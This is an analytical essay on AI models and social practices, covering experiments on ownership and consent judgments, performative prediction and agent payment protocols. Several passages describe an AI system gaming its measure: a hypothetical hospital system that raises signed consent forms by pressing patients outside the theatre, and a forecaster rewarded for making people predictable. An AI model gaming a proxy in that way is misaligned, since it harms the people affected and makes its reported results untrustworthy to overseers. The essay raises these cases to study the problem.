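Pairs of people soon settled on names for the figures, such as "the ice skater". Pairs of GPT-5 copies kept describing triangles and angles at length, but they repeated each other's wording closely and rarely failed. Each kind of pair had developed wording that worked for its own members. In mixed pairs, people often proposed short names that GPT-5 didn't adopt. When GPT-5 described a figure to a person, it was no more likely to reuse wording that had worked than wording that had failed.

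In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use short comparisons, as people do. Its messages became as short as people's, and accuracy improved a little, but mixed pairs still did clearly worse than human ones, so style wasn't the only difficulty. Jones and colleagues suggest that people and models interpret the figures differently, but the experiment doesn't test this directly. The results for pairs of models conflict with an earlier study by Zeng and colleagues, in which such pairs became less accurate over time.

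### What models say about ownership and consent

The tangram game requires a new convention, whereas questions about ownership and consent draw on practices that people have written about for centuries. In *Who Owns That?*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 42 disputes to 108 people in China and to 24 model configurations (particular models with particular settings). In one dispute, a smith forged a sword from someone else's iron. Each respondent divided 100 points among the claimants.

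On average, a model and a person agreed on 69.8 per cent of the points, about as often as two people agreed with each other (70.0 per cent). Two models agreed more often, on 82.9 per cent of the points, and the models' answers varied only about a third as much as people's. Models also shared a single view in 28 of the disputes, compared with 18 for people.

Where people disagreed, the models sometimes took one side and sometimes gave an answer in between. One group of people gave the smith about 14 points and a larger group gave about 70, and the models agreed with the larger group. In a dispute over a tent that a couple had shared, some people gave the partner who bought it 51 points and others gave all 100. The models gave 70, which neither group would accept. If the two groups follow different practices, the models' answer doesn't describe who owns the tent under either one, much as an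 average over villages with opposite boundary stones would give the wrong owner in both.

The models also seemed to give more weight than people did to what others think. When others acknowledged a later holder as the owner, the models' scores for that holder were 16 points higher than when others did not, while people's scores were 4 points lower. This difference would matter for a counterfeit note that everyone accepts. But the disputes differed in other ways too, so recognition may not explain the gap.

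In *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), eight models judged whether someone who agreed because of a lie had consented. Like the people in Sommers's 2020 paper, seven of the models saw more consent when the lie was about something that mattered more to the victim but left the basic act unchanged. If each model had answered by tossing a coin, seven or more would have matched the human pattern about one time in 28. However, the models aren't independent, because they learn from much the same text, which may include Sommers's paper. The result at least shows that the seven models don't simply repeat the standard legal view that a lie about something important cancels consent.

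Tests of how models interpret rules have given mixed results. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) found that models, like people, consider both a rule's text and its purpose when judging whether someone has broken it. The result held when the instructions were reworded. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) found that models' answers about the ordinary meaning of legal language were not robust, and at best moderately correlated with people's. A model may therefore respond to the same considerations as people and still be a poor guide to what they would say in a given case.

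A questionnaire can't show whether a model has one variable for ownership or many separate associations about swords, tents and necklaces. Researchers could give a model two descriptions of a field, one of the neighbours' conduct and one of the tax records, and look for a pattern of activity inside the model that meets two conditions. An observer should be able to recover the pattern from either description, and it should account for what the model takes the two to have in common. Researchers could then change the pattern and see whether the model's predictions about both the neighbours and the tax office change too.

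### Is a model trained on people's writing outside the practice?

The newcomer among the apple trees had only people's conduct to learn from, whereas a language model learns from what participants write when they buy land, break promises and complain about each other. This writing is excellent evidence of practices but patchy evidence of statuses. Novels and court cases explain at length what a promise commits someone to, but they don't mention what Ben promised Ann on the lane. A model can therefore arrive having learned what a villager knows about promising and still need someone to tell it that Ben made a promise. Because it has learned the practices of many communities, it also has to work out which one it is dealing with.

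Someone can know a practice without taking part in it. Anagnou and Salge discuss an experiment by Zhu and colleagues in which a model answers a factual question after reading that several other participants all gave the same wrong answer. The model often abandons the right answer it gives when asked alone. A person might do this to avoid looking foolish, but the other participants are only lines of text and can't react. Anagnou and Salge call this an *emulated regularity*. Human communities kept up the habit of conforming by rewarding and punishing their members, and the model copies the habit without belonging to any of them. A child may also copy a custom that nobody enforces any longer, but the child's neighbours could start enforcing it again.

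But the copied habit can respond to social pressure. In experiments by Bito and colleagues, which Anagnou and Salge also describe, models voted in simulated meetings on questions with no right answer. Five of the six models went along with their colleagues more often under social pressure, for example when the ballot was named instead of secret. Anagnou and Salge think that such habits could become real norms among agents that can reward and punish one another. To check, researchers could remove the agents' ability to reward and punish and see whether the habit disappears. They would have to measure what the agents do, since a model may apologise for breaking a rule and then break it again.

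By this standard, a model could be an outsider in one setting and a participant in another. Even the naming game is hard to classify. The model is prompted to say which letter "Player 1" should pick, as if it were an observer, but the program then enters its answer as Player 1's move. The next agent to meet Player 1 gains or loses points depending on that move, and remembers the letter.

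## What happens when the modeller acts on its model?

In the naming game, a model that chose Player 1's letter also changed what the next agent remembered. Outside the laboratory, people often act on forecasts. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge her more interest, and a council that expects a traffic jam may warn drivers away. The variables that explained people's behaviour before the forecast may not explain what they do after someone has acted on it.

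### A trade-off that people learned to expect

By the 1960s, economists had noticed that unemployment tended to be low when prices were rising fast. Many concluded that a government could have permanently higher output if it accepted permanently higher inflation, and the large statistical models of the time implied the same. Lucas (1976) argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that the pattern would fail once a government tried to exploit it.

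His explanation starts with sellers who can't see every price. Suppose a baker finds that bread is selling for more than he expected. If only bread has gone up, he gains by baking more, but if everything has gone up equally, he gains nothing. He can't tell which has happened, so he assumes a bit of both and bakes a little more. Across the economy,

output above trend = s × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

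where s depends on how much of a surprising rise sellers put down to their own product.

Suppose inflation has varied around 2 per cent for years, everyone expects 2 per cent, and s is 0.5. An economist's data will show that each extra point of inflation comes with half a per cent more output. From this, the economist might predict that permanently raising inflation to 6 per cent would give 2 per cent more output every year. Output may rise that much in the first year, but once bakers expect 6 per cent, the extra output is 0.5 × (6 − 6) = 0, and only the inflation remains. The value of s can change too. If the general price level becomes more erratic, a surprising price at the bakery is weaker evidence about bread in particular, so bakers respond less and s falls.

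The economist's model lacked a variable for expected inflation. It could still predict well while people's expectations stayed at 2 per cent, because a constant explains no correlations. Lucas therefore denied that success in short-term forecasting shows a model can compare policies. Villagers can likewise leave a practice out of their thinking as long as it doesn't change.

He also estimated how large the errors could be. Economists had calculated the effect of a tax credit for investment as if firms expected it to last for ever. In his simplified model, a credit that is typically on for one year and off for five has about 4.5 times that effect, because firms hurry to invest before it ends. He thought outsiders could predict such responses only if they and the people affected understood the policy in the same way, which he saw as a reason for governments to announce their rules.

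### A bank that causes defaults

Engineers usually deal with changed behaviour by retraining a model on newer data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, asked when this process settles down. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences what it predicts. Write θ for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that people produce when someone acts on its predictions. A model with settings θₛ is *performatively stable* if no other settings would do better on the data it brings about:

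θₛ minimises the average error on D(θₛ)

Retraining a stable model just returns the same model.

Suppose a bank forecasts what share of its borrowers will default, and charges more interest when the forecast is higher. If it charged the lowest rate, 6 per cent would default. Each percentage point in the forecast adds enough interest to push another 0.4 per cent of borrowers into default:

defaults = 6 + 0.4 × forecast

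The bank starts with a forecast of 6 per cent and replaces it each year with the latest default rate.

| Year | Forecast | Defaults that follow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0% | 8.4% |
| 2 | 8.4% | 9.4% |
| 3 | 9.4% | 9.7% |
| 4 | 9.7% | 9.9% |

The forecasts approach 10 per cent, where the model is stable because 6 + 0.4 × 10 = 10. If each point in the forecast instead added 1.2 points of defaults, the forecasts would run 6, 13.2, 21.8 and 32.2 per cent and keep rising.

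Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

Here ε limits how far the data shift for each unit of change in the model. The curve of the error measure must bend upwards at a rate of at least γ, so that one setting is clearly best, and its slope must not change faster than β when the settings or the data change. If the bank measures error by the squared difference between forecast and outcome, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1, which 0.4 meets and 1.2 doesn't.

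*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of later work, stresses that the guarantee disappears if any of the conditions fails. For example, if every driver reads the same traffic forecast, a predicted jam on a lane makes them all avoid it, and a predicted clear run makes them all take it. A model retrained each day on the previous day's traffic would alternate between the two forecasts forever and always be wrong.

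A stable forecast also has drawbacks. At the bank's stable point, four borrowers in every hundred default only because the bank expected defaults. The stable forecast does not have the smallest error either. Its average squared error is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. If the bank instead forecast that nobody would default, and charged accordingly, 6 per cent would default and the average squared error would be only 0.06. This second forecast is false, but its error is smaller because it makes borrowers behave more predictably. A system rewarded for accuracy therefore has some reason to make people easier to predict, which is good for the borrowers in this example but may not be good for people in other cases.

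### An agent that predicts itself

Retraining corrects a model only after people have reacted to it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that try to anticipate the reaction by treating themselves as part of the world and predicting their own future actions as well as what they will observe. An agent's predictions converge on the truth if its initial hypotheses include the true account of the world, including the agent itself. This holds even when other agents are learning about that agent at the same time.

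An agent that predicts its own choices also gets evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose every villager has an AI assistant, and all the assistants run the same model. Ben's assistant works out that he could graze his cows on Ann's field at night without anyone noticing. If the assistant includes itself in its model of the world, it should expect that if it advises him to do this, the other assistants will give their owners the same advice, and then nobody's field will be safe, including Ben's. An assistant that treated its own choice as separate from the world might not take this into account.

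Meulemans and colleagues show that agents of this kind can cooperate with their own copies in games where standard theory predicts that both will cheat. The result is about ideal agents, whose hypotheses cover every universe a computer could simulate, so it is a standard for judging real systems, not a method for building them. It also assumes that prediction is the difficult part, but an assistant could predict exactly how the village would respond to its advice and still have the wrong goal.

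### More signatures, the same consent

A modeller can easily go wrong by stating its goal in terms of markers. Perdomo and colleagues tested their theory with a simulated bank and the records of 18,357 real borrowers. To get a better score, the simulated applicants could alter three of the ten markers the bank used to predict repayment, such as how many credit lines they had open. The researchers assumed that these changes did not affect whether the applicants would repay.

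The system doing the modelling can do the same. Suppose a hospital rewards an AI system for each signed consent form, and 80 of every 100 patients are willing to have the operation they are offered. At first the system sends the forms a week ahead, with a number to call. It then discovers that more patients sign if they are given the form as they lie on a trolley outside the operating theatre, while the staff wait.

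| Per 100 patients | Form sent a week ahead | Form given outside the theatre |
|---|---|---|
| Willing patients | 80 | 80 |
| Willing patients who sign | 76 | 80 |
| Unwilling patients who sign | 1 | 18 |
| Total signatures | 77 | 98 |
| What a signature, or its absence, reveals about willingness | 0.49 bits | 0.05 bits |

The system in this invented example has improved by more than a quarter on the hospital's measure, but nobody has become more willing, and the form has lost nine-tenths of its value as evidence. The communicative view holds that consent is an act, not a state of mind, but it also requires the yes to be free, so its defenders needn't count the extra signatures as consent either.

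The system might have an excellent model of which patients were willing and use it to decide whom to hurry. It wouldn't have to forge anything or misunderstand consent. Finding the right latent in an AI is therefore not enough, because the AI's goal may refer to the marker rather than the latent.

### Seven records and four bribes

The hospital might do better with several markers, for instance by also interviewing patients after the operation and counting how many change their minds before it. Redundancy helps for a new reason once the modeller acts instead of only watching. When many people keep separate markers of the same status, it is hard to change most of them without changing the status too.

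Suppose seven people each keep some record of who owns Ann's field, and a buyer trusts whichever name the majority give. Ben wants to sell the field although it isn't his, and each record-keeper has a 10 per cent chance of accepting a bribe, independently of the others. He needs at least four of them:

P(four or more accept) = Σ C(7, k) · 0.1ᵏ · 0.9⁷⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 4 to 7 ≈ 0.27%

Ben's most reliable way to get all seven to name him is to buy the field from Ann, and then they would be right.

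Now suppose one firm keeps four of the seven records. Ben then needs to bribe only that firm, and his chance of success rises to 10 per cent, about 37 times what it was. The buyer still sees seven records and may feel just as safe.

An AI system that many people consult can remove the independence of their conduct in the same way, without a bribe. Suppose the villagers consult a system that forecasts what share of them will treat the field as Ann's, and someone retrains it each year on the actual share. One villager in five checks the deed and rightly treats the field as hers. The rest follow the forecast, so if it is 30 per cent, 30 per cent of them treat the field as Ann's. If the system starts by wrongly forecasting that nobody will, the share is 20 per cent in the first year, 36 in the second, 49 in the third and 89 in the tenth. The villagers who check the deed slowly correct the mistake,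 because they keep each year's share above the forecast.

If nobody checks, the forecast of zero comes true every year. Any other forecast would too, because ε has risen from 0.8 to 1 and every model is now stable. The villagers' conduct would match the system's forecast perfectly and would no longer be evidence of who bought the field.

### Signing for an agent

Some AI systems now create markers directly by buying things and accepting terms on a person's behalf. In 2025 Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, to record what the person authorised. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, calls each signed authorisation a *mandate*. A *checkout mandate* shows the seller that the agent may buy particular items, and a *payment mandate* shows the payment companies that it may pay for them.

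If Ann is present, she sees the exact purchase and signs for it. Otherwise the protocol works in stages. Suppose she wants a plough for at most 400 euros.

1. She reads the limits on a screen run by ordinary, predictable software, not by a language model, and signs them. This *open* mandate also names the cryptographic key that her agent will use.
2. The agent finds a plough for 380 euros, and the seller signs a description of the sale.
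3. The agent signs *closed* mandates for that particular sale. The payment mandate includes a digital fingerprint of the seller's description, so nobody can use it to pay for something else.
4. The seller and the payment companies each check the signatures and whether the sale falls within Ann's limits.
5. Each side returns a signed receipt. The agent can't try another purchase under the same limits unless it has received a rejection for the first.

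AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, so other parties verify its work with ordinary code. If Ann later disputes the purchase, the fingerprint can link the seller's documents to the payment companies' documents. "Ann authorised this sale" is then very nearly an exact natural latent over the two sets of records. But both sets depend on her one signature, so more copies would be no better evidence of whether she understood the limits or wanted that plough.

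In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026), a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School who also runs an AI company, gives an example of what such records leave out. Wagman writes that "authorization to spend is not authorization to judge" and describes a family that asks an agent to plan a holiday for up to $5,000. The agent books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts a counteroffer from the airline's agent that quietly removes the checked bags. Every payment is within the budget, and every company delivers what the agent ordered.

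Two programs made the agreement about the bags, and neither the family nor anyone at the airline may have read it, so it may be a promise with no human witnesses. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) describes a new open standard that deals with part of this problem. The standard records the terms that an agent accepted before buying, and stops riskier choices until a person approves them.

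As of late 2026, the industry is still writing most of the common rules. Google and Mastercard gave their designs to the FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry body behind passkeys, whose working groups began drafting standards in April. In September the alliance's director was still calling for open standards in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026). EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for payment cards, has published a draft framework for comment. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) describes a proposed service that would let the companies in a card payment look up what the customer had authorised. It also reports that 56 per cent of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37 per cent would let it authorise payments. Users of OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched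 in November, must still approve every purchase.

The law is less developed than the technology. Wagman points out that existing card protections may help some customers, but that no rule settles who pays when an agent stays within its spending limit but misjudges what the customer wanted. The loss could fall on the customer, the AI company, the seller, the shopping platform or the payment company. Wagman proposes deciding this in advance, perhaps by assigning the loss to whoever could have prevented the mistake most cheaply. Wagman would also require agents to be loyal to their users. Loyalty matters because an AI company that earns commission from sellers would be rewarded for signed mandates, much as the hospital's system was rewarded for signed forms.

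### Whose permission does the harvester need?

A mandate for a plough expires within days, but a general instruction such as "respect property" could stay in force for decades while the practice it refers to changes. If Ann sells her field, the instruction is still clear, because ownership has changed under the same rules. It is harder to interpret when the rules themselves change or people stop following any.

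Suppose villagers give an AI system this instruction while the land register determines who owns each field, and the register names Ann as the owner of one field. Some years later they stop using the register and accept that a field belongs to whoever appears on a list the system publishes. In March the list names Ben as the owner of that field, and he sows barley there. In July it names the mill. In August the system must decide whose permission it needs before sending a harvester into the field.

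| What "property" refers to | Whose permission | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The practice when the villagers gave the instruction | Ann's | The register names her |
| The practice now | The mill's | The current list names it |
| The role of property in any society | Ben's | He sowed in the belief that he could harvest |

The case for Ann is that the villagers had the register in mind when they gave the instruction, and that the system can't move a fixed target. But fixing the practice preserves its injustices. A system told in 1850 to respect property in the American South would have gone on treating people as property after the abolition of slavery.

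Following the current practice avoids this, and we normally expect people to do so. After England changed its rules on squatters, a solicitor who kept applying the old ones would have been wrong about who owned the land. The mill's claim is weak because the system itself writes the list. The system could take every field in the village and give it to the mill, and by the rules now in force it would have respected property throughout.

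Ben's claim rests on what property is for. People want to know who may use what, so that they can make plans and avoid fights, and a list that changes between sowing and harvest defeats that purpose. The role of property can also guide a system when a practice lapses. If the register and the list were both lost, the system could still take into account that Ben had sown the barley. However, Ann might fairly complain that she had made plans too, and many rules could serve that role, so a system told to serve it would have to choose among them.

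The theorem about natural latents can't settle what the villagers meant by "property", because it compares latents over the same observables. The old practice explains conduct before the change, the new one explains conduct after it, and the role explains what many societies have in common. Each could be a natural latent over its own data, and the word alone doesn't settle which data they meant.

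For most changes, current practice seems the best reading of the concept, since people have to be able to reform their own institutions. The exception is a change the system itself caused, because the system would then be treating its own past output as a reason to act, as with the forecast that came true every year because nobody checked the deed. Before harvesting, a cautious system would ask Ann, Ben and the mill, without counting its own list as evidence for any of them.
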